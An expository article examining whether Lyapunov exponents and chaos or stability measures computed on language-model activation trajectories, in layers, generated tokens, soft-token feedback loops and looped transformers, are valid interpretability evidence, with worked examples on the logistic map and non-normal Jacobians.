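# Can chaos and stability statistics on neural activation trajectories be trusted as interpretability evidence?

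## The terms, and what has been claimed about language models

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network arrives at its output by examining its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. In a language model, these numbers change from layer to layer and from word to word as the model produces text. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers treated these changes as the path of a point through a space with thousands of dimensions. They measured the path with tools from the theory of dynamical systems, which physicists and physiologists had long applied to weather, fluids and heartbeats. Some of these tools measure stability, which is whether a small disturbance dies out. Others test for chaos, in which a small disturbance grows until nobody can predict the system's future in practice. The researchers have made strong claims from these measurements, for example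 that a model's reasoning is chaotic, or that instability inside a model reveals which answers it has made up. How far to believe these claims depends first on what "stability" and "chaos" mean when applied to a language model.

### States, exponents and attractors

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule. The state is the full set of numbers that determines what the system does next, and the rule turns the present state into the next one: $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$. For a swinging pendulum, the state is two numbers, its angle and angular velocity. The angle alone isn't enough, because a pendulum passing through the vertical may be moving left or right. The system is deterministic if the same state always leads to the same next state. A trajectory is the sequence of states the system passes through. Researchers also use that word for a sequence of recorded activation vectors, whether or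 not each vector is a complete state.

Researchers study stability by starting two copies of the system very close together and watching the gap between them. Over a single step, a small gap $\delta$ becomes roughly $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the rule. In one dimension the Jacobian is the slope of $f$, so a slope of 3 triples a small gap and a slope of 0.5 halves it. In many dimensions it can stretch gaps in some directions and shrink them in others.

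The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average rate of this growth over the long run. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, give the standard definition:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ \lim_{d_0 \to 0} \frac{\ln (d_t / d_0)}{t} \right]$$

Here $d_0$ is the initial size of the gap and $d_t$ is its size after $t$ steps. A tiny gap grows by a factor of about 1.1 per step if the exponent is 0.1, and shrinks if the exponent is negative. The inner limit makes the initial gap infinitesimal, so the gap stays small enough that only the local slope of the rule matters. The outer limit takes the number of steps to infinity, so the result does not depend on which stretch of the trajectory someone measures.

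Experiments can't run for infinite time, so researchers compute a finite-time exponent, which is the same growth rate over a limited number of steps. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a tutorial review, describes how these values scatter when the window is short and converge to the true exponent as it lengthens. A cruder method is to run two copies of the system a small but finite distance apart, plot the logarithm of the distance against time and fit a line. The slope is a divergence rate, which approximates the exponent only while the distance stays small.

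Chaos is bounded, non-repeating motion of a deterministic system with a positive largest exponent. A positive exponent alone is not enough. The rule $x \to 2x$ doubles every gap, but its states run off towards infinity and are easy to predict. In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate but stay within a limited region, so the rule must fold the region back on itself as well as stretch it. In practice, researchers use a working criterion. For example, *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) counts a run as chaotic if the largest exponent is positive and a search finds no period. The edge of chaos is where the largest exponent is close to zero, so disturbances neither grow nor fade quickly.

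An attractor is a set of states that trajectories from nearby starting states approach and that the rule maps to itself, so a trajectory that reaches the set stays there. For a pendulum with friction, the attractor is a single state, hanging still. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle or a strange attractor, which is a fractal set on which the motion is chaotic.

A transient is the system's behavior before it settles. Transients can last a long time and look chaotic even when the system later comes to rest. That is why *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), a study of networks that feed their own state back at every step, discards a warm-up period before computing exponents.

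### Two starts a millionth apart

The logistic map is about the simplest system that shows all this. It takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and returns $4x(1-x)$, which is also between 0 and 1. Applying it repeatedly from 0.3 gives 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225 and so on, and the values never settle.

For a one-dimensional map, the exponent defined above is the average of $\ln|f'(x)|$ along the trajectory, and here the slope is $4 - 8x$. The size of that slope ranges from 4 at the ends of the interval to 0 in the middle, so some steps stretch a gap and others squeeze it. The average is easier to find with $x = \sin^2\theta$. Then $4x(1-x) = 4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta = \sin^2 2\theta$, so each step doubles the angle and therefore the gap between two angles. Converting angles back to $x$ doesn't change the long-run average, so the exponent is exactly $\ln 2$, about 0.693, for almost every starting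 point.

The table below shows two runs of the map, one starting from 0.3 and the other from 0.300001. The last column gives the growth rate calculated from the start of the run up to that step.

| Step | Distance between the runs | Growth rate so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | – |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.026 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 21 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
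| 25 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

Twenty doublings multiply a gap by about a million, so a gap of a millionth grows to the whole width of the interval in about twenty steps. The distance then saturates, meaning it has no room to keep growing and fluctuates instead. It falls from 0.91 to 0.09 in a single step and is back up to 0.83 by step 25.

If we kept dividing by time, the measured growth rate would fall towards zero, although the exponent of the map is $\ln 2$ throughout. By step 100 the measured rate could not exceed $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)/100$, or 0.14. This is why the definition takes the limit of an infinitesimal gap before the limit of infinite time. Any finite gap leaves only a short window for measurement, and starting with a gap ten times larger shortens that window by three or four steps. Growth is uneven even within the window. Between steps 16 and 17, the gap shrinks from 0.071 to 0.027.

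### How a transformer produces text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes each layer's operation as $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$, meaning that layer $\ell$ computes an update from the vector it receives and adds the update to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Within each update, attention mixes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, then works on each token separately. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) examines Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

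After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. It divides the logits by a number called the temperature, $T$, and a function called the softmax turns the results into probabilities, so that a token with logit $z$ has probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$. Suppose the two leading candidates have logits 2 apart. At $T = 1$ the first is about 7 times as likely as the second, and at $T = 0.5$ about 55 times. In the limit of zero temperature, the model always chooses the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Because this removes the random draw, the same prompt produces the same text, apart from rounding effects in the hardware. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

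All these vectors form a grid, with one column for each token and one row for each layer, and *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) analyses them as a grid. A trajectory can naturally be drawn through it in two ways. A layer-wise trajectory follows one token's vector through the layers of a single forward pass. A token-wise trajectory stays at one layer and goes from one generated token to the next. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) call the first kind vertical and the second horizontal.

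The choice matters because a layer-wise trajectory is short and its rule changes at every step, since each layer has its own weights. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, puts the number of layers at between 6 and about 100 and argues that only finite-time versions of exponents and attractors make sense for layer-wise trajectories. A token-wise trajectory can run for thousands of steps under the same rule. But the vector at one layer only partly determines the next token, because attention draws on the whole preceding text. Recording that vector alone is a little like recording the pendulum's angle without its speed.

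### What researchers have claimed

The boldest claim, about reasoning, comes from Jaca and colleagues, who made tiny changes to the input of a small reasoning model, decoded greedily, and interpreted the way the runs diverged as a signature of chaos. Li and colleagues attribute chaos to the deeper layers, where disturbances tended to grow from one layer to the next. In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, Tomihari and Karakida (2025) claim that good models operate at the edge of chaos. Their experiments, mostly on Sudoku puzzles, used looped networks, which apply the same attention layer repeatedly.

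Two further claims are about stability. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026), Chytas and Singh observe that prompts on one subject, such as the Harry Potter books, end up close together at a particular layer, and they call the place where the prompts gather an attractor. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), Luan, Li and colleagues connect instability with hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements. They train a probe, a small network that takes the model's activations as input, to estimate whether the model can answer correctly.

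| Claim | Study | Statistic | Time axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning is chaotic | Jaca and colleagues | Slope of log distance between two runs; number of tokens until they first differ | Generated tokens |
| Deep layers are chaotic | Li and colleagues | "Quasi-Lyapunov exponent": log ratio of a disturbance after and before passing through layers | Layers |
| Models run at the edge of chaos | Tomihari and Karakida | Largest Lyapunov exponent, from Jacobians | Repetitions of one attention layer |
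| Concepts are attractors | Chytas and Singh | Shrinking distance between prompts' activations; their average serves as the attractor | Layers |
| Instability marks hallucination | Luan and colleagues | Confidence of a probe, with a training penalty if it rises as the disturbance grows | Layers, but only three of them |

These statistics have little in common beyond their vocabulary. Tomihari and Karakida come closest to the formula with the two limits because their networks apply one rule repeatedly. Li and colleagues add "quasi" to the name because a language model has few layers, and those layers differ from one another. The method of Luan and colleagues involves no exponent. It takes the name "Lyapunov" from the same mathematician's stability theory, which uses a quantity that changes steadily in one direction as a system approaches rest.

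The findings are also hard to reconcile. Li and colleagues report that disturbances spread in the deep layers, whereas Jaca and colleagues, who used different models and disturbed them differently, saw disturbances level off in the middle of the network and shrink towards the end.

### What would make such a number evidence

A statistic of this kind can support an explanation of a model only if it measures what it is named for, differs from what a suitable null comparison would give, and is relevant to the model's computation.

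Psychologists call the first requirement construct validity, which means that a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. They needed the idea for things like personality, which nobody can check directly, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to tests of language models. A Lyapunov exponent meets this requirement only if there is a state, a rule that acts on it repeatedly, a small enough gap between trajectories, and enough steps before that gap saturates. A number that fails here may still be useful under a plainer name. For example, the growth of a disturbance from layer 10 to layer 20 is a good measure of sensitivity, but calling it chaos becomes a problem when someone then draws conclusions that hold only for chaotic systems.

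A famous brain-scanning study shows why null comparisons are needed. Neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people in social situations, and under the standard analyses of the day, regions of its brain appeared to respond to social emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that several interpretability methods, including causal analyses, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. One remedy is an untrained baseline, the same statistic computed on the same architecture with random weights. Another is surrogate data, artificial data that keep chosen properties of a recording and randomize the rest. The right null depends on the claim. If the claim is that *reasoning* is chaotic, a comparison with random weights is not enough, because any fluent text from the trained model might give the same number. The statistic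 would also have to differ when the trained model writes something that takes no reasoning, such as a list of stock phrases.

A statistic can pass both of these tests and still measure only a by-product. Hard questions, for example, might make a model's activations less stable and its answers less accurate without the instability causing the errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this as a question of causal validity, which it splits into necessity and sufficiency. Its necessity score is the share of performance lost when the researcher replaces a component's activations with reference values. If accuracy falls from 80 to 20 percent, the score is 0.75. Sufficiency is whether the component alone preserves the behaviour.

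Researchers cannot remove an exponent from a network in this way, so the test has to be adapted. If instability causes false answers, reducing it while changing as little else as possible should also reduce false answers. A detector does not have to pass this test. A score that reliably flags hallucinations on new questions is useful even if instability has nothing to do with them, but its success does not show that the theory behind it is right.

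## When a language model is a system that can have a Lyapunov exponent

A Lyapunov exponent is defined as a growth rate in the limit of infinite time. This limit may not exist, because the rate could keep fluctuating as the run gets longer. In 1968, Valery Oseledets proved that the rate converges for a large class of systems. His theorem lets physicists speak of a system's exponent, rather than only the growth rate in one experiment. Whether anyone can do the same for a language model depends on whether the model meets the theorem's conditions.

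### What the theorem requires

The same rule must apply at every step and map each state to another state of the same kind, so that it can be applied again. The rule must also be differentiable, because the exponent measures how it stretches infinitesimal gaps between states.

A less familiar condition is that the system has an invariant measure, which is a distribution of starting points over the possible states that stays the same after every step. For example, if a million starting points for the logistic map, $4x(1-x)$, are chosen so that the angles $\theta$ in $x = \sin^2\theta$ are evenly spread, each step doubles the angles and leaves them evenly spread. Almost every point moves, but a histogram of the $x$ values keeps its shape. A typical long run then visits each part of the interval with a steady frequency, so the average stretching along the run converges. A continuous rule that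 keeps its states inside a closed and bounded region has at least one invariant measure, so in practice a researcher has to check that the states stay bounded.

Under these conditions, almost every starting point has a set of exponents, called the Lyapunov spectrum, with one exponent for each dimension of the state. One exception is the starting point 0 in the logistic map. A run that starts at exactly 0 stays there, and the slope at 0 is 4, so its growth rate is $\ln 4$ instead of $\ln 2$. A system can also have several invariant measures, for example one for each attractor, and then the largest exponent depends on where the run starts.

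How long a run has to be depends on the system. *A New Route to Chaos through the Geometric Composition of Non-Normal Amplification* (2026) explains that the finite-time exponent approaches the true one as the accumulated stretching lines up with a single direction. The misalignment after $L$ steps shrinks roughly like $e^{-L(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)}$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the two largest exponents. If they differ by 0.1, this factor falls to 1 percent after about 46 steps. In a system with thousands of dimensions, neighbouring exponents can be much closer, so the run may have to be much longer.

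### Layers

A layer-wise trajectory doesn't meet the conditions of the original theorem, because each layer has its own weights and so applies a different rule. Mathematicians have extended the theorem to rules that change from step to step, but the changes must follow fixed statistics, as they do when each rule is drawn at random from the same collection. A trained model's layers don't meet that condition, because their roles change with depth. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) describes how, in many models, attention mixes information between tokens mostly in the early layers, while late layers refine the prediction of the next token. A pass through the layers is also too short to take a limit, so only finite-time exponents make sense here, as Farid argues.

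One token's vector isn't the complete state on this axis either, because attention brings in the vectors of earlier tokens at every layer. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, the state at each layer is about four million numbers.

Boundedness causes a more practical problem. Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer with depth, and a disturbance usually does too. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones changed one input vector and compared how fast the disturbance and the residual stream grew. The rates were nearly equal in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. In two models of about 70 billion parameters, the residual stream grew much faster, so the disturbance shrank as a fraction of it. A researcher could call such a network unstable based on absolute distances, or stable after dividing by the length of the vector. Both are legitimate measures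 of sensitivity over a stated range of layers, provided the researcher states which distance they used.

### Ordinary text generation

When a model writes text, the same network does run at every step, but each step adds a token to the context. Farid describes generation as a random process whose state is that whole context, meaning the prompt and everything written so far. The process therefore never returns to an earlier state, so the usual theory of invariant measures doesn't apply directly. Even when a model gets stuck on "is it is it is it", only the most recent tokens are periodic. The full context keeps growing and can eventually change what comes next.

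The vector at one layer can't substitute for the context, because it leaves out information that the model can still retrieve. For example, two copies of a detective story might differ only in a clue in the first chapter. Much later, both copies might produce almost the same vector at layer 20 for the word "the". When the detective then names the murderer, attention retrieves the clue and the two trajectories separate. Someone who had recorded only that vector would see a tiny gap grow suddenly and might conclude that the dynamics are unstable, even though the full states already differed in a way the recording missed.

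Tokens are also discrete, so the smallest change to a text is one token, and the limit of an infinitesimal gap has no meaning for text. A researcher can change an activation by a millionth, but under greedy decoding the next token either stays the same or switches to another one. With sampling, two identical copies of the model given the same prompt will soon produce different texts because their random draws differ. Using the same draws in both runs removes this noise, but the context still grows and the tokens are still discrete.

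Suppose the model decodes greedily and sees only the last $W$ tokens. This removes both the noise and the growth, so the rule is deterministic and its state stays the same size. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^W$ possible states, so the run must return to an earlier state within $V^W$ steps and then repeat exactly. Chaos in the strict sense is therefore impossible. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has a vocabulary of 151,936, a window of one token forces a repeat within 151,936 steps. With a window of 1,000 tokens, the limit is a number with 5,182 digits, which is too large to predict whether an experimenter would see a repeat.

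A simulated logistic map must also repeat eventually, because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. But the simulation approximates a continuous map that has a Lyapunov exponent. Greedy text generation doesn't approximate such a map unless somebody constructs one.

### Feeding back an average of tokens

Jones constructed such a system, the soft-token map. At each step, the model's next input is the average of all the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input), weighted by the tokens' probabilities, instead of the embedding of one chosen token. If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.7 and "it" 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the embedding of "is" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "it". Other researchers had already used such averages in a method called Soft Thinking, which lets a model reason without choosing a single token at each step.

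The context stays the same size because the new average replaces the old one. The model reads a fixed prompt, which is a short system message followed by "Hello!", and then a single vector $x$. It computes logits $z(x)$, and the map returns

$$F(x) = E^{\top}\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(z(x)/T\big),$$

where $E$ is the table of embeddings and $T$ is the temperature. Then $F(x)$ takes the place of $x$ after the same prompt. Later positions can't affect earlier ones in these models, so the prompt's activations never change, and $x$ is the whole state. In Qwen2.5-0.5B it has 896 numbers.

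This map meets every condition. A weighted average of embeddings can't lie outside the region the embeddings span, so all states stay within a bounded region after the first step. The operations inside the network are smooth, so the derivative exists and is bounded there too. (Mixture-of-experts models are an exception. They send each token through only some of their parts, so the map can jump when the routing changes.) Oseledets' theorem therefore applies, and the exponents Jones measured over a few hundred steps estimate limits that exist.

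In models that use the same table of embeddings for input and output, the derivative has a simple form:

$$DF(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\,J(x)$$

The Jacobian $J$ describes how the network's final hidden vector responds to a small change in $x$. The matrix $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's next-token probabilities. It is large when the probability is spread over several tokens with very different embeddings, and close to zero when one token is almost certain.

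With only two candidate tokens, of probability $p$ and $1-p$, the part of the formula outside $J$ is proportional to $p(1-p)/T$. If their logits differ by 2, $p(1-p)/T$ is about 0.025 at a temperature of 10, because dividing by $T$ makes it small. It is 0.105 at a temperature of 1. At 0.2 it is only about 0.0002, because the leading token has nearly all the probability and a small nudge hardly changes the average. Gaps therefore have the best chance of growing at intermediate temperatures. In four long sweeps without any other intervention, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, interspersed with periodic behaviour. The transformer also matters, because if it simply passed its input through, an energy-like quantity would fall at every step in these models, and the loop could neither cycle nor become chaotic.

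Jones also used steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, as a second control parameter. On one grid of temperatures and steering strengths for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30 percent of the settings counted as chaotic, although about a quarter of a random sample of these turned out to be long transients. Without steering, Jones swept fourteen dense models (those without expert routing) over a regular grid of temperatures and found chaos in eleven.

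A model may not have a single exponent. In one setting, the loop's exponent depended on the starting state, even with the same prompt, temperature and steering. From one state, the loop repeated "is it" and had an exponent of −1.29. From another, it moved irregularly between paragraphs beginning "The question" and "The existence", with an exponent of 0.095.

The chaos here is real, but we can learn little about reasoning from it. When Jones replaced the entire prompt with one random vector, 8 to 10 percent of the tested settings were chaotic, compared with 7 percent for the original prompt. The system also retains nothing of its earlier outputs except the latest average, and Jones notes that ordinary generation, in which the context grows, is a different system.

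### Looped transformers

Looped transformers meet the conditions in a setting closer to how people use language models. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) describes the usual design. Some opening layers turn the prompt into vectors, a shared block of layers updates those vectors several times, and some closing layers convert the result into probabilities for the next token. The prompt doesn't grow during these updates and the model doesn't sample any tokens, so the obstacles from ordinary generation disappear. The state is the vectors of all the tokens taken together.

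Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, distinguishes loops that receive only their current state from loops that also receive the original input at every pass. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), which tracks hidden states in eight models, calls the first kind carry loops and the second re-read loops. For a given prompt, each kind applies the same rule at every pass. Many designs also normalize each token's vector at the end of a pass, which keeps the states bounded.

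*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* (ICML 2026) reports spectra for two such models. Ouro-1.4B was mildly chaotic, while Huginn-0125 converged in every dimension. Blayney and colleagues used a simpler method on four models. They ran each loop 128 times on 256 school mathematics problems and measured how far each layer's vectors were from their values on the last pass. The table combines both sets of results.

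| Model | Passes in training | Re-reads input | Behaviour over 128 passes | Lyapunov spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | No | Keeps drifting | Mildly chaotic |
| Huginn-0125 | 32 | Yes | Settles quickly | Convergent |
| Retrofitted Llama | 32 | Yes | Settles quickly | – |
| Parcae 770M | 8 | Yes | Settles quickly | – |

The two methods agree where they overlap. Drift over 128 passes could mean either chaos or very slow convergence, which are hard to distinguish using distances between hidden states. The spectrum can distinguish them because a positive exponent indicates chaos.

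In the three convergent models, the state after each complete pass settles to a fixed point. Within a pass, the vector still moves from layer to layer, and its value after each layer settles to a different point. The retrofitted Llama has six layers in its loop, so a researcher who recorded the vector after every layer would see it cycle through six points, even once it had stopped changing from one pass to the next. Because the model repeats the whole block, the exponent has to be a rate per pass.

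Blayney and colleagues found that about 0.02 percent of tokens in Huginn didn't converge, with some circling indefinitely instead. A long system prompt raised the non-converging share to 0.14 percent. They set the thresholds for this classification by eye and advise caution about the exact figures.

Much of the difference between the models seems to come from their architecture. Blayney and colleagues also tested untrained 12-layer networks with random weights. Most versions settled when they re-read the input, and none was stable without it. Ouro's normalization made the network unstable even with re-reading. The ICML study also supports this explanation, because Huginn's largest exponent showed the same regime early in training and kept it across eight checkpoints. Such an exponent is good evidence about the architecture, but to use it as evidence about what a model has learned, a researcher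 would have to show that it differs from the untrained network's exponent.

Another difficulty is that Ouro was trained with four passes, while an exponent describes what happens over many more. Its chaos is a property of the loop, but most of that behaviour lies outside the range in which the model was trained to give good answers. Stability does matter when people try to extend that range. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 passes, using a single number, $\rho$, to control how much of the state carried over from one pass to the next. With $\rho = 0.25$, the model's predictions stayed steady up to 128 passes, while with $\rho = 1$ the vectors kept growing and the predictions got worse. Because little else differed between these models, this is better evidence that instability does harm than a comparison between finished models would be.

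The most stable loop isn't necessarily the best one, since a loop is useless if it settles to the same state for every question. Labovich proves that, for almost all choices of weights, a loop that doesn't re-read its input has only isolated fixed points. The weights determine these points, and the input can only select among them. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* reports a trade-off between stability and effectiveness in existing designs. It proposes a training penalty that pushes the loop towards stable fixed points and is meant to preserve its accuracy.

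Tomihari and Karakida, who place good models at the edge of chaos, propose a loop that adds the original input and the output of attention to the state, then normalizes the result:

$$X_{t+1} = \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(X_t + \eta\,(C + \mathrm{Attention}(X_t))\big)$$

Here $C$ is the input and $\eta$ is the step size. Normalization divides each token's vector by its length, so it shrinks small differences when that vector is long, and in their experiments it lowered the largest exponent. The exponent is well founded here, but its link with performance is a correlation in small networks built for puzzles. Huginn, a language model, converges clearly and still keeps or improves its performance when it runs for more passes than in training. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether convergence helps or restricts reasoning.

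### A transformer with a known answer

None of these models has a correct exponent to compare against. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) studies one that does, a transformer with only 8,304 parameters trained to predict the next value of the general logistic map, $rx(1-x)$. The model receives $r$ and the current $x$ as continuous numbers, not as words. During training, $r$ lay between 2 and 3, where the map settles to a fixed point. The paper then tests the model by feeding its predictions back to it at larger values of $r$, where the true map can be chaotic.

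If the model sees only the latest value, its state is one number between 0 and 1, and the conditions hold. If it sees the last four values, its state is all four, even though it still outputs one number at a time. The researchers therefore calculated slopes along the orbits only for the one-value version.

At $r = 3.8$, they discarded 2,048 steps and measured over the next 2,048, obtaining an exponent of 0.422 for the true map and 0.431 for a model partway through training. The two differ by about 2 percent, in a regime outside the model's training data. They also trained a transformer on the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection. The match was looser, 1.04 against 0.90 at the standard parameters, but the sign was right at all ten settings tested.

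At $r = 3.9$, the fully trained logistic model settled into a cycle of three values with an exponent of −0.099, although the true map is chaotic there. The estimate was correct for the network, which had learned a slightly different map whose periodic windows lie at different values of $r$. More accurate predictions did not always bring the long-run behaviour closer to the truth. Between 6,000 and 10,000 training updates, the average squared error of a single prediction outside the training range fell by more than three quarters, while the mismatch between the model's long-run distribution of values and the true one nearly tripled. A correctly measured exponent describes the network that produced the trajectory, and it can have the wrong sign for the process the network imitates.

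## Growth rates computed from the model's own derivatives

The software that trains a neural network can also differentiate it exactly, whereas a cardiologist who suspects that a heartbeat is chaotic has only recordings to work with. If a network applies a fixed rule repeatedly, as a looped transformer does, a researcher can compute its Lyapunov exponent from the Jacobians along a single trajectory. This method doesn't need a second run, so it avoids the problem that the gap between two runs eventually stops growing.

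The derivatives are also very accurate. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones checked them for the soft-token map, the loop that feeds a model the average of its predicted token embeddings. Two exact methods agreed to about one part in ten trillion. Jones also estimated the derivatives by nudging the state and dividing the change in the output by the size of the nudge. The relative error of this estimate was 2 to 5 billionths at best, because the map's curvature distorts it when the nudge is large and rounding error distorts it when the nudge is tiny.

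### Multiplying the Jacobians

Over $K$ steps, a small gap $\delta$ becomes $J_{K-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\,\delta$, where $J_t$ is the Jacobian at step $t$. The largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$, or norm. Farid uses it to write the finite-time exponent as

$$\Lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\,\ln \sigma_{\max}\big(J_{K-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\big).$$

If the system has a largest Lyapunov exponent, $\Lambda_K$ approaches it as $K$ increases. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (Clark, 2026) defines the whole spectrum in the same way, from all the singular values of the product.

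Computing the product directly fails on long runs. With an exponent of 0.1, the stretching after 1,000 steps is $e^{100}$, which is too large for the usual 32-bit number format. Almost every starting vector also swings towards the direction that grows fastest, so information about the slower directions disappears. The standard remedy is to follow a few perpendicular unit vectors and keep resetting them:

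1. Multiply each vector by the current Jacobian.
2. Apply a QR decomposition, which splits the matrix of stretched vectors into two factors. The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors again, and the diagonal of $R$ holds the factors by which the vectors stretched.
3. Record the logarithms of those factors and continue from the new unit vectors.
4. At the end of the run, average the logarithms for each vector. The averages estimate the exponents, with the largest first.

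The second vector's factor includes only its growth at right angles to the first, so it doesn't repeat the first result. To find only the largest exponent, a researcher can follow one vector, and the QR step reduces to dividing that vector by its length.

The method works even when the Jacobian is too large to store in memory. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, the Jacobian of one layer has about 17 trillion entries. Automatic differentiation can multiply it by a vector without building the matrix, using about as much compute as running the layer a few times.

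### Why stretching at every step is not chaos

A tempting shortcut is to take the norm of each Jacobian separately and average the logarithms. The result is a one-step rate, and it can have the wrong sign. Consider a system whose Jacobian is the same at every step:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns $(x, y)$ into $(4y,\ 0.1x)$. It stretches $(0, 1)$ to $(4, 0)$, so its norm is 4 and the one-step rate is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. The next step shrinks $(4, 0)$ to $(0, 0.4)$. Two steps multiply every vector by 0.4, so the exponent is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.4$, or −0.46. Every gap therefore shrinks toward zero over many steps, even though any single step quadruples a gap along the second axis.

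The QR method gives the correct result. A vector that starts as $(1, 0)$ shrinks tenfold, then stretches fourfold, and repeats this cycle. The logarithms of these factors alternate between −2.30 and 1.39, with an average of −0.46. The finite-time exponent takes longer to settle when the number of steps is odd. It is 1.39 after one step and 0.16 after three, so measuring only three steps would wrongly indicate growth in a system that contracts. The exponent falls to −0.09 after five steps and −0.44 after 101.

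Such a matrix is non-normal, meaning it has no full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Its norm is larger than the size of its largest eigenvalue, which here is only 0.63. When the same Jacobian applies at every step, the eigenvalues give the correct exponent, $\ln 0.63 \approx -0.46$. When the Jacobian changes along the trajectory, the eigenvalues can give the wrong exponent too. A second matrix, which turns $(x, y)$ into $(0.1y,\ 4x)$, has the same norm and eigenvalues as $J$. If the two matrices alternate, $(0, 1)$ becomes $(4, 0)$ and then $(0, 16)$, so the gap grows fourfold at every step and the exponent is 1.39. The growth depends on whether each step leaves the gap pointing in a direction that the next step stretches.

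*A New Route to Chaos through the Geometric Composition of Non-Normal Amplification* demonstrates this in systems that physicists have studied for decades, including the Ikeda map, a two-variable model of light circulating in an optical cavity. Changing a parameter from 3.0846 to 3.0836 turned a stable cycle of 40 states, with an exponent of −0.080, into chaos with an exponent of 0.047. Yet the average logarithm of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue rose only from 0.0476 to 0.0477, and the distributions of the norms were nearly identical. The researchers had to multiply ten consecutive Jacobians before the two cases showed clearly opposite signs.

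They also tested whether the order of the Jacobians was responsible. They stored about a million Jacobians from a stable cycle in another two-variable map and shuffled them. Shuffling changed the exponent from negative to positive, unless they kept runs of at least eight consecutive Jacobians together. Shuffling has no effect in one dimension, where each Jacobian is a single number and the order of multiplication makes no difference, so averaging $\ln|f'(x)|$ gives the right answer for the logistic map.

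### How many steps a language model needs

In a language model, the discrepancy can be much larger than the exponent itself. Jones computed one-step rates for the soft-token map in Qwen2.5-0.5B at many combinations of temperature and steering strength, and all were positive, whether the loop was chaotic or periodic. The median rate was 2.98 per step at the chaotic settings and 2.57 at the periodic ones, while the median exponent at the chaotic settings was only 0.30.

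The one-step rate is an upper bound on the exponent, because the norm of a product can't exceed the product of the norms. A negative rate would therefore rule out chaos, but a positive rate wouldn't establish it.

The bound gets tighter when researchers multiply the Jacobians in blocks before taking norms. For 24 settings, Jones compared the bound from 32 steps with the exponent over the next 2,000. In the chaotic cases, the bound's median excess over the exponent fell from 2.72 per step with single Jacobians to 0.32 with blocks of eight and 0.036 with one block of 32. With blocks of one, two or four steps, the bound had the right sign in 13 of the 24 cases. For single steps, that is no better than calling every setting chaotic. With blocks of 16, the sign was right in 22 cases, and a related average over overlapping windows of 17 to 29 steps got it right in 23. About twenty steps were enough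 to determine the sign in this sample, but the theory gives no general rate of convergence, and another model might need more.

Worst-case bounds are even looser. The soft-token map must settle to a single fixed point above a certain temperature, because dividing the logits by a large number makes every Jacobian small. Jones's estimate of that temperature was at least 2,700, but the chaos in the sweeps without steering ended at a temperature below 2.

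The distinction matters for the claim that good models run at the edge of chaos. Tomihari and Karakida found that their most accurate looped networks had largest exponents of about 0.1, just on the chaotic side of zero. They informally describe the exponent as a time average of the logarithms of the Jacobian's singular values, but anyone who followed that description literally would compute a one-step rate. An error a tenth as large as the one in Jones's loop could change the sign of an exponent of 0.1.

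### The quasi-Lyapunov exponent

Li and colleagues define their quasi-Lyapunov exponent for the layers of an ordinary transformer, where only finite-time growth rates make sense. If a disturbance $\delta_m$ at layer $m$ has become $\delta_{m,n}$ at layer $n$, the exponent is

$$\lambda_{m,n} = \frac{1}{n-m}\,\ln\frac{|\delta_{m,n}|}{|\delta_m|}$$

in the limit of a small disturbance.

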